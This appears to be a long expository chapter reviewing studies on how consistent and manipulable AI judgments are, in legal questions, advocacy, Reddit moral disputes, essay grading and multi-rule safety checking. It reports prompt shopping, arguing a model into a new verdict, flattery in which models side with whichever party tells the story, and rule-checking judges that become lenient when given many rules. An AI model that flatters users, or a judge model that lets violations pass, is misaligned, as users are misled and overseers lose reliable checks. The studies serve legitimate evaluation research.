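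Some areas of law have a better standard than public opinion. In contracts, the aim is to find the term that the parties would have written. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) takes terms that real parties did write and tests whether an interpreter can recover them from the surrounding text. It reports that the interpreters and methods it tested can do so accurately. This is good evidence that interpretation is more than guesswork, and AI models can take the same test. The test helps less with a public rule like the one in Deleon, which has no hidden original term to recover.

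The argument easily becomes circular without an outside standard. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27, or 73 percent. He also often found Claude's reasoning more persuasive than the Court's. If he is right, agreement with the Court no longer measures Claude's accuracy, and readers have to rely on Unikowsky's judgment.

### When a better argument changes the verdict

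A good judge is open to persuasion, so some changes in wording should change a verdict. To test AI advocates, Suttle and Lillis had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) write 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each on 15 split appeals. Twenty judge models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, ruled on pairs of opposing arguments.

Each advocate was assigned at random to either side of a case, so if only the merits mattered, every advocate would win about half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, the range was 63 to over 90 percent. The larger commercial models were steadier judges than most, but the stronger advocate in the most unequal pairs still won 66 to 79 percent of the time with them.

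Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two sides. In a separate test, each judge decided without reading any argument and then read a single argument for the side it had ruled against. It read this argument either afresh or as a reply to its earlier answer.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changes when order is reversed | Changes after one-sided argument, read afresh | Changes after one-sided argument, in reply |
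|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(The first three rows show the higher of two reasoning settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro after the first column.)

GPT-5 nano seems the hardest to persuade in the first column, but that is probably not a merit. The other columns suggest that it could barely tell a strong argument from a weak one, so neither advocate had much of an advantage.

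Some of the verdicts that flipped after a change of order would have flipped anyway if the same question had been asked again. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92 percent of the time. At that rate, two separate answers would differ in about 8 to 15 percent of cases, so the 11 percent of Gemini's verdicts that flipped may have nothing to do with order. For Claude, the same calculation gives 3 to 6 percent, well below the 18 percent observed. Order therefore probably did affect Claude's verdicts, although no legal rule makes who is named first relevant.

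A good judge responds to an argument when it contains something that bears on the answer. If one side points out that the legislature amended the statute last year, the verdict should change, however clumsily the lawyer makes the point. But if both sides have made the same points and the smoother version wins, the judging is defective, because a party who can pay for a better advocate is buying the result.

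Suttle and Lillis tried to find out which was happening. They had the same advocate model argue against itself, with one copy given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content matters. But its share of the wins ranged only from 51 to 68 percent, and the summary did little to close the gap between strong and weak advocates. Style may explain some of that gap, though a stronger advocate may also choose and apply the same arguments better. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The models were apparently responding to some qualities that these readers did not value.

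Human judges also respond to good lawyers. Asylum seekers with a lawyer won almost three times as often as those without. The study did not test human judges, so it cannot show that models are worse. But if the judge is a model that anyone can use, a litigant can try out twenty drafts on it before the hearing and file the one that wins most often, which isn't possible with a human judge. The richer party could afford more drafts and better models to write them. Letting the opponent reply reduces this advantage, because the judge then reads both sides, but does not eliminate it.

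### What a lawyer could gain from choosing the words

If a chatbot's answer decided the trampoline case, the contractor's lawyer would need a yes and the insurer's lawyer a no. Among answers that took a side, the formal wording gave a yes about 67 percent of the time and the casual wording gave a no about 86 percent of the time. Each lawyer could pick the helpful wording and would probably get the desired answer on the first try. With three tries, the chance of getting it at least once would be about 96 percent for the contractor's lawyer and 99.7 percent for the insurer's. Both could then truthfully tell the court that they had asked a chatbot a plain question, and quote its reply.

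The insurance disputes suggest this might work widely, at least with older models. In 133 of the 138 disputes (96 percent), GPT-4 gave each verdict on at least one of the nine versions, so a lawyer who tried all nine could have found support for either side. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". Not every version would be usable, because a judge would wonder why anyone had asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. Reversing "yes or no", or swapping options A and B, would attract much less attention.

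A lawyer can also choose which question to ask. Deleon's lawyer would ask for the definition, since all thirty answers emphasised bodies and objects. A prosecutor would do better to describe the gun and ask whether the cashier was free to move. Both questions sound fair, and neither lawyer would have to resample. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that a lawyer could also argue with the model in the same chat until it changes its answer, then quote only the last one.

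Such an answer helps a lawyer only as much as the court relies on it. In Deleon it carried no weight, because precedent settled the case. An opponent with the time and skill can produce a contrary answer, and the two will probably cancel out. The lawyer gains most when the other side has no lawyer, or when the law is unsettled and the judge is looking for something to settle a close question.

A judge who consults a chatbot alone has no opponent to suggest a different wording of the question, and may shop for a favourable answer without meaning to by stopping at the first one that seems right. Newsom saw this danger and asked other models so that he would not rely on ChatGPT's answer just because it matched his own view. Unlike a lawyer who reports one favourable answer to the court, he also printed his question and all thirty answers, so anyone who doubts the result can try different words.

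## Chatbot verdicts on everyday moral disputes

A judge who asks a chatbot about a legal phrase can check the answer against dictionaries and precedents, but someone who asks whether they treated a girlfriend badly has no such reference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how steady these verdicts are, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged the posts, which date from January to March 2025 and so were less likely to have been in the models' training data.

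The forum has five verdicts:

- "You're the Asshole" means that the narrator is at fault.
- "Not the Asshole" means that the other party is at fault.
- "Everyone Sucks Here" means that both are at fault.
- "No Assholes Here" means that nobody is at fault.
- "Not Enough Info" means that the post leaves out something that would settle the matter.

Some flips among the five verdicts matter more than others. The narrator is still at fault if the verdict changes from "you" to "everyone", but not if it changes to "nobody".

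### How often a model disagrees with itself

Each model first judged every original post three times at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 percent of the posts and DeepSeek on 86.6 percent, with the other two models in between.

Three runs reveal little about any single post, so the researchers also put 200 of the posts to each model 15 times. They summarised the spread of the answers with normalized entropy:

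normalized entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over the verdicts) ÷ ln 5

Here p is the share of the 15 answers that gave a particular verdict, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1 if each verdict appears three times. If 12 answers blame the other party and 3 blame nobody, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.50, and dividing by ln 5 (1.61) gives 0.31. A 14–1 split gives 0.15, and an 8–7 split gives 0.43.

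The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. One dissenting answer in 15 on every post would produce roughly DeepSeek's average, but so would 12–3 splits on half the posts and complete agreement on the rest. In the second case, a person shopping for a verdict would do much better on the split posts. The measure also ignores which verdicts are involved, so a split between "you" and "everyone" scores the same as one between "you" and "nobody".

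### Trivial edits and retellings

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were trivial edits that deleted a sentence, changed a detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant remark. Two retold the whole story, one in the first person without the forum's slang and one in the third person about "the main person". The other six added a sentence meant to sway the verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that each kept the core conflict of the original post.

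The four models gave about 129,000 judgments on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict on the original post.

| Model | Three runs disagree | Flips expected from chance | Flips after trivial edit | Flips after retelling | Flips after persuasive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
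| Qwen2.5 | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

The researchers conclude that trivial edits changed little beyond the models' ordinary noise because the 7.5 percent flip rate lies within the 4 to 13 percent range for disagreement among three runs, but these rates count different things. Three runs disagree if any one of them differs, whereas a flip compares a single new answer with the usual verdict. If a post receives only two different verdicts, chance alone should produce flips at between one third and two thirds of the three-run rate, the range in the "expected from chance" column. The flip rate after trivial edits exceeded that range for every model except DeepSeek. The edits therefore probably do change the verdict on a few posts in a hundred, perhaps because the deleted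 sentence sometimes mattered.

Retelling the story had a much larger effect. The third-person version flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts and the first-person version 21.3 percent. The researchers attribute this to the change in point of view, but the original posts were already in the first person. The first-person version removed the forum language, and the models also received instructions and labels worded to match. Part of the 24.3 percent average therefore probably comes from removing the forum context. Of all the disputes, 37.9 percent kept their verdict through the trivial edits but flipped after a retelling.

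Irrelevant text can also shift a verdict by setting a mood. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), models read a short passage about something like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before judging 250 posts from the same forum. Unpleasant passages had their largest effect on a small model, making "everyone" verdicts 7.1 percentage points more likely. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on these posts.

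### Which disputes are fragile

How often a verdict flipped depended heavily on the original verdict. Verdicts against the other party flipped after 8.9 percent of the rewrites, verdicts against the narrator after 29.8 percent, "everyone" after 50.6 percent, and "nobody" after 54.0 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives the rate for "nobody" as 30.2 percent without explaining the difference, but even that is more than three times the rate for verdicts against the other party.

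Verdicts of shared blame and no blame are close calls. If both people behaved slightly badly, a small change in emphasis can make only one of them seem at fault. Of the original verdicts, 55.6 percent went against the other party, so most disputes on the forum did not fall into either category.

How much a model's verdicts varied when the wording stayed the same also helped predict which ones would flip after a rewrite. When normalized entropy, the measure of this variation, was about 0.05, the researchers' statistical model put the chance of a flip at 15 to 25 percent. At 0.4, the chance was 35 to 55 percent. Someone shopping for a favourable verdict could therefore ask a few times in the same words to judge whether rewording the story is worth trying.

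Across all the rewrites, 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The share was 28 percent for GPT-4.1 but 78 percent for Qwen, partly because Qwen seldom used the intermediate verdicts.

### Why self-defence often backfired

In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and tried gently to talk her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault, and the fourth gave a verdict against the girlfriend. The rewritten post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he had been wrong. Three of the four models then gave verdicts against him, and Claude's response described him as "paternalistic".

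Across all the posts, adding a sentence of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Self-criticism had the expected effect, and reporting other people's criticism raised the share most, by 4.3 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

The rewriting instructions may explain some of the backfiring more simply. They also told Gemini to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and "I felt bad for blowing up" disappeared from one post. A narrator who feels no regret is arguably more at fault than one who does, so a model that changed its verdict may have been responding sensibly to the missing evidence. To test this, researchers would have to add the self-defence and leave the regret in.

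### The format of the question

In the last part of the study, the researchers kept each of 1,200 texts, some original and some rewritten, the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. In one format the model gave its verdict and then explained it, and in another it explained first. In a third, the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions. Any two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time.

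That figure is too low for an ordinary mix of posts. The sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, so the fragile "everyone" and "nobody" cases made up half of it. The figure also includes some chance variation. Even allowing for both, the format had a large effect on some models. On the sample's 100 original posts, moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when the format stayed the same.

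The researchers also gave the models the story without instructions, the test closest to how people confide in a chatbot. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent of the answers gave advice without a verdict. Another model sorted these free-form answers. It matched human raters only about half the time when choosing among the five verdicts, but did much better at telling whether an answer blamed the narrator. Sorting errors can't easily explain such a large fall in blame.

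Four models built to reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts on the same 1,200 texts 19.4 percent of the time when the format changed.

### Repeating the text or retelling the story

On most disputes, someone shopping for a favourable verdict gains little by sending the same text again. When given the same post three times, a model gave more than one verdict on about 8 percent of posts, averaged over the four models. Retelling the dispute once changed the verdict 24 percent of the time. Switching models worked about as well, since two models disagreed about the same post 29 percent of the time on average.

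After a retelling, 1,254 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them and 1,852 changed the other way, partly because most verdicts had favoured the narrator to begin with. Someone shopping for a favourable answer can ignore the verdicts that turned against them.

This kind of shopping doesn't require bad faith. People who get an unwelcome verdict naturally explain the situation again and add whatever they think the listener missed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also worry about fairness, because the outcome depends partly on how well someone tells a story.

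### Newer models, asked again

Two later studies put identical moral questions to newer models more than once. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 well-known dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Huang later sent some of the same prompts to three of the models again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 percent of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna matched its earlier answers only 85.6 percent of the time after just three to fourteen days, so its lower figure probably reflects chance in its answers more than any change to the model over time.

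*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on hospital cases in which two patients need the same scarce treatment and one of them has smoked, drunk heavily or otherwise harmed their own health. The models rated how responsible that patient was. Each model received each version of a case in ten separate sessions, and the most common rating came up 63 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the question.

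It would be a mistake to rank the models by these numbers, because the studies measured different things.

| | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Huang | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 5 verdicts | 2 options | 5 or 7 ratings |
| Temperature | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| What the figure counts | All 3 answers match | 2 answers match | Share of 10 answers that are the most common |
| Result | 87–96% | 86–99% | 63–84% |

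If a question has two possible answers and a model gives one of them 80 percent of the time, two of its answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and three will match 52 percent of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). The model could therefore score 80, 68 or 52 on that question, depending on whether the score is the share of the most common answer, the match rate for two answers or the match rate for three.

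Measured consistency also depends on the number of possible answers. The hospital study counts "agree" and "somewhat agree" as different answers, although a model that switches between them has hardly changed its verdict. Huang also asked for ratings on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and a model gave exactly the same rating every time in only 40 percent of cases.

The forum and dilemma figures can be roughly compared. When there are only two verdicts, pairs of answers disagree two thirds as often as sets of three. Two answers from the older models would therefore match 91 to 97 percent of the time on the forum posts, which is close to Huang's range. The comparison doesn't clearly show that newer models are more consistent, but Huang used a higher temperature and different questions, so some improvement is possible.

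Huang's main finding is a better reason not to trust a repeated answer. A person who approves of something should say yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?", but Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off tended to say no to both. It was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it required the word "yes" than when it required "no". Of the models Huang tested, it was both the most consistent when a question was repeated and the most affected by the question's form. With reasoning on, most of this effect disappeared. Much older models showed the same weakness when legal questions were rephrased.

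### Flattery and chance

Two people in a quarrel could consult the same chatbot and each come away believing they were right. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave models opposing accounts of conflicts from the same forum. The models supported both sides in nearly half the cases, according to van Nuenen and Sachdeva.

Chance alone could not easily produce that result. If a model ignored who was asking and sided with the first party with probability p, it would support both people only if it picked the first party when the first asked and the second party when the second asked. The chance of that is p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25 percent. A rate near 50 percent means the verdict depends on who tells the story.

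Flattery means favouring the user more than the facts in their account support, so some of those cases may not be flattery. If nobody was at fault, the model can consistently tell both people that they did nothing wrong. In real quarrels, the two sides also leave out different facts, and a sensible friend who heard only one account might side with the person who gave it.

Repeating a question from the same side can reveal random variation in a chatbot's verdicts, but not flattery, because a flattering model supports that side almost every time. A model that supports the person asking 95 percent of the time, whichever side they are on, looks very consistent when the question is repeated, yet it supports both parties in about 90 percent of disputes (0.95²). A majority vote over many repeats will not remove this bias. Telling the story from the other person's side can reveal it, provided the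 facts stay the same.

Models flatter some users more than others. The man who insisted he had done nothing wrong about the tea got a worse verdict, so models do not simply adopt the user's stated opinion. Flattery seems more likely when the user does not ask for a verdict, as in the test without instructions, where models seldom blamed the narrator alone. A stored memory profile had a similar effect in the study by Jain and colleagues. The first answer will probably be kind, so a person seeking comfort has little need to shop for a favourable one.

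### Can a mixed set of verdicts be right?

Variation in a model's verdicts may reflect real disagreement, though this section has so far treated it as a defect. Suppose informed people divide 60 to 40 over a quarrel. A model that always sides with the majority is consistent, but its users don't learn that four in ten people disagree. If its verdicts also split 60 to 40, they reflect the division of opinion more accurately. On this view, a model that always gave the same verdict on a contested question would be suspect.

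Each user usually sees only one answer, so forty percent would get the minority verdict, stated as firmly as the majority one. Only someone who asked many times would discover the split. The model would also treat like cases differently. The split may not reflect human opinion, since changing the position of the instructions changed many of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

A better answer would describe the disagreement and identify what it depends on. The model could give that answer in every session, so it would be stable without being one-sided. The forum's verdicts partly allow for such an answer, but the test format discouraged it. When models had to pick a label, they chose "not enough info" in 2 percent of cases or fewer, while about a fifth of the free-form answers gave no verdict. That share is probably an overestimate, because the model that sorted the answers chose this category more often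 than the human raters did.

Hedging on every dispute would be no better. Verdicts against the other party rarely flipped, and someone whose partner has plainly treated them badly deserves to be told so. A model should say that opinion is divided only when it is, and, as with the split appeals, the consistency of the model's own answers is not a reliable sign of whether people disagree.

In another example, a set of hospital cases, both patients need a kidney and have the same prospects, but one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. Of the people surveyed in an earlier study, 67.6 percent would give the kidney to the patient without that history, about 29 percent would decide at random, and 3.2 percent would give it to the patient with that history. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6 percent of trials, and most of them did so nearly every time. A user who asked the question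 ten times would not learn from the answers that most of the people surveyed had chosen differently.

The majority of people may still be wrong. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on whether past behaviour should count, and the models' answers included a respectable reason for ignoring it, that patients deserve equal treatment. But a patient's family told only to "decide at random" would not know that this is a minority view or that it rests on a principle they might reject.

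Verdicts on everyday disputes also leave out the question that decides the case. In the tea quarrel, neither "nobody is at fault" nor "you are at fault" addresses whether asking "are you sure?" was concern or pressure. The boyfriend could think about that question, and discuss it with his girlfriend, whichever verdict the model happened to give him.

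## AI graders and rule checkers

Much of what AI models judge is text. A judge model may score a student's essay, pick the better of two chatbot replies or check whether a reply broke a company's rules. People usually see only the totals, which can decide a model's place in a public ranking. Developers also use the verdicts as rewards when training new models. An unreliable judge can therefore do harm even if nobody is shopping for a favourable answer.

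### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest test of a judge's consistency is to give it the same items twice and count how often its verdicts match. This count can mislead if one verdict is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that appears 95 percent of the time. Two runs that assigned it at random at that rate would match on 90.5 percent of items (0.95² + 0.05²).

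They therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if the verdicts always match, 0 if they match only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they match less often. A common standard for good agreement is 0.8.

Suppose two judge models each read ten essays twice and pass or fail them.

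| | Pass both times | Fail both times | One of each | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Second judge | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.11 |

Each judge changed its verdict on two essays, so the observed disagreement is 0.2 for both. The first judge gave 10 passes and 10 fails in all. Two verdicts picked at random from that mix would differ half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The second judge gave 18 passes and 2 fails. Random verdicts in those proportions would differ only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.18, or −0.11. Its 80 percent agreement comes entirely from passing nearly everyone, and it never failed the same essay twice. (The full formula has a small correction for short lists, which this example leaves out.)

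For scores on a scale, alpha can treat a change from 3 to 4 as a smaller disagreement than a change from 1 to 5.

### Picking the better of two answers

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on several grading tasks. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, a yes-or-no task, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. All three were less consistent on MT-Bench, where the judge reads chatbot conversations and picks the better of two chatbots or calls a tie. Qwen 3 again had the highest alpha, 0.56, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of items.

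Haldar and Hockenmaier report that turning off random sampling, so that the model always gives the same verdict, lowered its agreement with people on the summaries.

| Judge model | One run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(Each figure averages the model's accuracy on consistent summaries with its accuracy on inconsistent ones.)

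Removing the randomness lowered the score by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with one ordinary run. That is no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it is stronger evidence that removing the randomness does not help than that it hurts. A majority vote beat a fixed verdict by more, 1.4 to 3.0 points. Some random mistakes cancel out in a vote, whereas a model with its sampling turned off makes the same mistake every time.

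Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer items and many more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. These flips were concentrated in certain pairs. The median flip rate was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20 percent.

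Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. When the judges scored each answer separately out of 10, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Forcing a judge to choose between such similar answers is likely to produce flips. The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, so some flips may be reactions to the order. A judge that always picked the first answer would split evenly between the two. This could explain why one pair still split evenly at temperature zero, which Yagubyan attributes to rounding and batching on the company's servers.

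The paper compares the judges' 86 percent self-agreement with an 81 percent figure for people on MT-Bench, but the two numbers measure different things. The 86 percent is how often a single verdict matched the same judge's majority over 50 trials, while the 81 percent is how often different people agreed with one another. The closest model equivalent of the 81 percent is the 76 percent rate at which the two judges' majority verdicts matched. Researchers would have to ask the same people twice to find a human equivalent of the 86 percent. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting such figures, which most studies of human graders in this field lack.

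Newer AI judges repeat most of their verdicts on ordinary material, probably more because of the material than because the models have improved. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent 972 pairs of answers twice to each of seven language models. The five models from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeated 91 to 98 percent of their verdicts on pairs covering tasks from code to role play, and 97 to 99.6 percent on maths and science questions. The two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, repeated 95 to 96 percent on the first group, within the range of the newer ones.

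### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small models score 300 short replies out of 100. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3 percent of the replies an identical score in all three runs. But its scores were 23 points too high and correlated at only 0.275 with the people's average, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The people's own scores correlated at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among them cannot explain the result. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, was less consistent, but its scores were closer to the people's.

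Lukassen and colleagues found a similar contrast in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Six of the eight models they tested repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts on the mixed pairs. But all eight changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which the 2026 language models rarely did. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

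Even Yagubyan's advice on repeated voting concerns only consistency. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time, but this measures agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, not whether that verdict was correct.

### Where the variation in essay scores comes from

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both consistency and accuracy. Twelve models from four companies scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times, so Sunkavalli could separate the variation in scores by source.

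| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic differ | 56.7% | 117 points |
| Topics differ | 3.5% | 29 points |
| Some judges are harsher overall | 16.7% | 64 points |
| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% | 59 points |
| Judges disagree about topics | 1.0% | 16 points |
| The same judge's score changes on rereading | 7.8% | 43 points |

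The variation when a model grades the same essay again is what the asylum discussion called occasion noise. Here it is smaller than either the differences in harshness between models or their disagreements about particular essays. Much of it came from Sunkavalli's temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to zero removed between 38 and 100 percent of it, depending on the model, but barely changed the models' harshness, which moved by no more than 9 points.

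One or two readings were enough for a reliable score in the technical sense, which asks whether the same judge would rank the essays much the same way again. The formula is

reliability = essay variance ÷ (essay variance + rereading variance ÷ number of readings)

With the average figures, one reading gives 13,716 ÷ (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, and two readings give 0.94. Sunkavalli calculated this separately for each model because some varied much more than others. Nine of the twelve models reached the usual standard of 0.80 with one reading, and the other three reached it with two.

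The formula leaves out how harsh a judge is and how it disagrees with other judges about particular essays, because neither changes when the same judge rereads an essay. Taking 200 points off every essay would not change a model's reliability by this measure.

The actual differences in harshness were about that large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points below the human marks on average, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above. Even after averaging three readings, Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points. If its scores varied between readings about as much as the average model's, its typical error would have been about 246 points with a single reading and about 242 with infinitely many. As Sunkavalli points out, extra readings bring the average closer to the judge's usual score, which may be far from the correct one.

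Comparing the judge with people helped more. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each model's average error, then subtracted that error from its other scores. The typical error across the twelve models fell from 191 to 160 points. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which a single correction for harshness can't remove.

Some of that remaining error may come from the human marks, which were taken from websites that correct practice essays. Nobody recorded how many people marked each essay. Sunkavalli therefore also tested the models on 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. The two people's average marks differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models were 15 to 33 percent apart. Comparing two people with eleven models exaggerates the difference, but in a fairer calculation the spread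 among models was still 8 to 15 times the spread among the trained markers. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model's marks differed more from a trained marker's than the two markers' marks differed from each other.

A school could easily miss these differences if it chose a grader by its correlation with human marks, as people often do. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant amount that a grader adds or subtracts, so it can't show that one model is 200 points harsher than another. But that harshness affects who passes. With a pass mark of 600, essays that passed under the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite made up 56 percent of the total.

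A student could get a higher grade by submitting the same essay several times and keeping the best score. If scores vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 43 points, five submissions would gain about 50 points and ten would gain about 67. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Llama 3.3 would gain 219 points on average with a single submission. Updates can also change scores when no one is shopping for a grade. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so students graded by the newer version would look much weaker than last year's, even if they wrote equally well.

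### One rule or fifty-seven

A rule checker has to apply many rules to one text, and its verdict can depend on how many of them it is given at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 chatbot conversations, using 57 short rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave.

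In one conversation, a parent asks for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old's sleep. The chatbot replies that short-term use is generally considered safe, gives a typical dose, and adds that in the parent's position it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. One of the 57 rules is "Provide information without giving regulated advice". When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only that rule, it found a violation because the reply gave specific doses and a personal recommendation about a child's medication. With all 57 rules, it considered the same points but concluded there were no "major violations" and cleared the reply on every rule, including the one about regulated advice.

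If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should agree. Liao and colleagues call a mismatch between them multi-rule inconsistency. They tested random selections of rules, and the share of conversations with a mismatch grew with the number of rules. It was roughly 10 to 30 percent with two rules, depending on the model, and 40 to 80 percent with all 57.

Part of this growth may be arithmetic. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of its single-rule checks on innocent conversations, and these mistakes are independent. With two rules, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 4 percent of those conversations. With 57 rules, the figure is 68 percent (1 − 0.98^57), even if the judge's verdicts on the whole set are perfect. The formula is the same as for resampling, with the number of rules in place of the number of tries.

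But the judges also assessed each rule differently when they saw it alongside others. In one version of the test, the judge had to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. The overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones, so the models could combine verdicts correctly. The individual verdicts, however, were more lenient than those the same judge gave when it saw each rule alone. Depending on the model, 65 to 79 percent of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency.

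The lenient verdict may sometimes be better. Many of the largest changes involved rules of style, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge given only "Be creative" might fault a plain answer about a medicine, and including the other rules would help make clear that the answer doesn't need to be creative. Courts also read a statute as a whole, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

Leniency is more worrying when a rule is supposed to be absolute. In another conversation, a passenger who feels "a bit buzzed" asks about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the chatbot tells them to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour when given only the rule on that subject, but that it encouraged safety when given all 57 rules. With the full set, all six judges were also less likely to find a breach of the rule against a model pursuing goals other than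 those it was given.

### Better prompts, more training and clearer rules

Requiring the judge to go through the rules one by one and write a verdict on each reduced the mismatches for three of the six models but increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5, so it was not a dependable fix. A model can check every rule in order and still interpret each one more leniently because the others are present.

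Further training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on a whole set of rules matched the one implied by its separate verdicts. On conversations held out of training, mismatches fell from 71 to 37.5 percent. The training changed 36 percent of the verdicts on the whole set but fewer than 4 percent of those on individual rules, so the model had not simply become lenient everywhere. It also reasoned at greater length.

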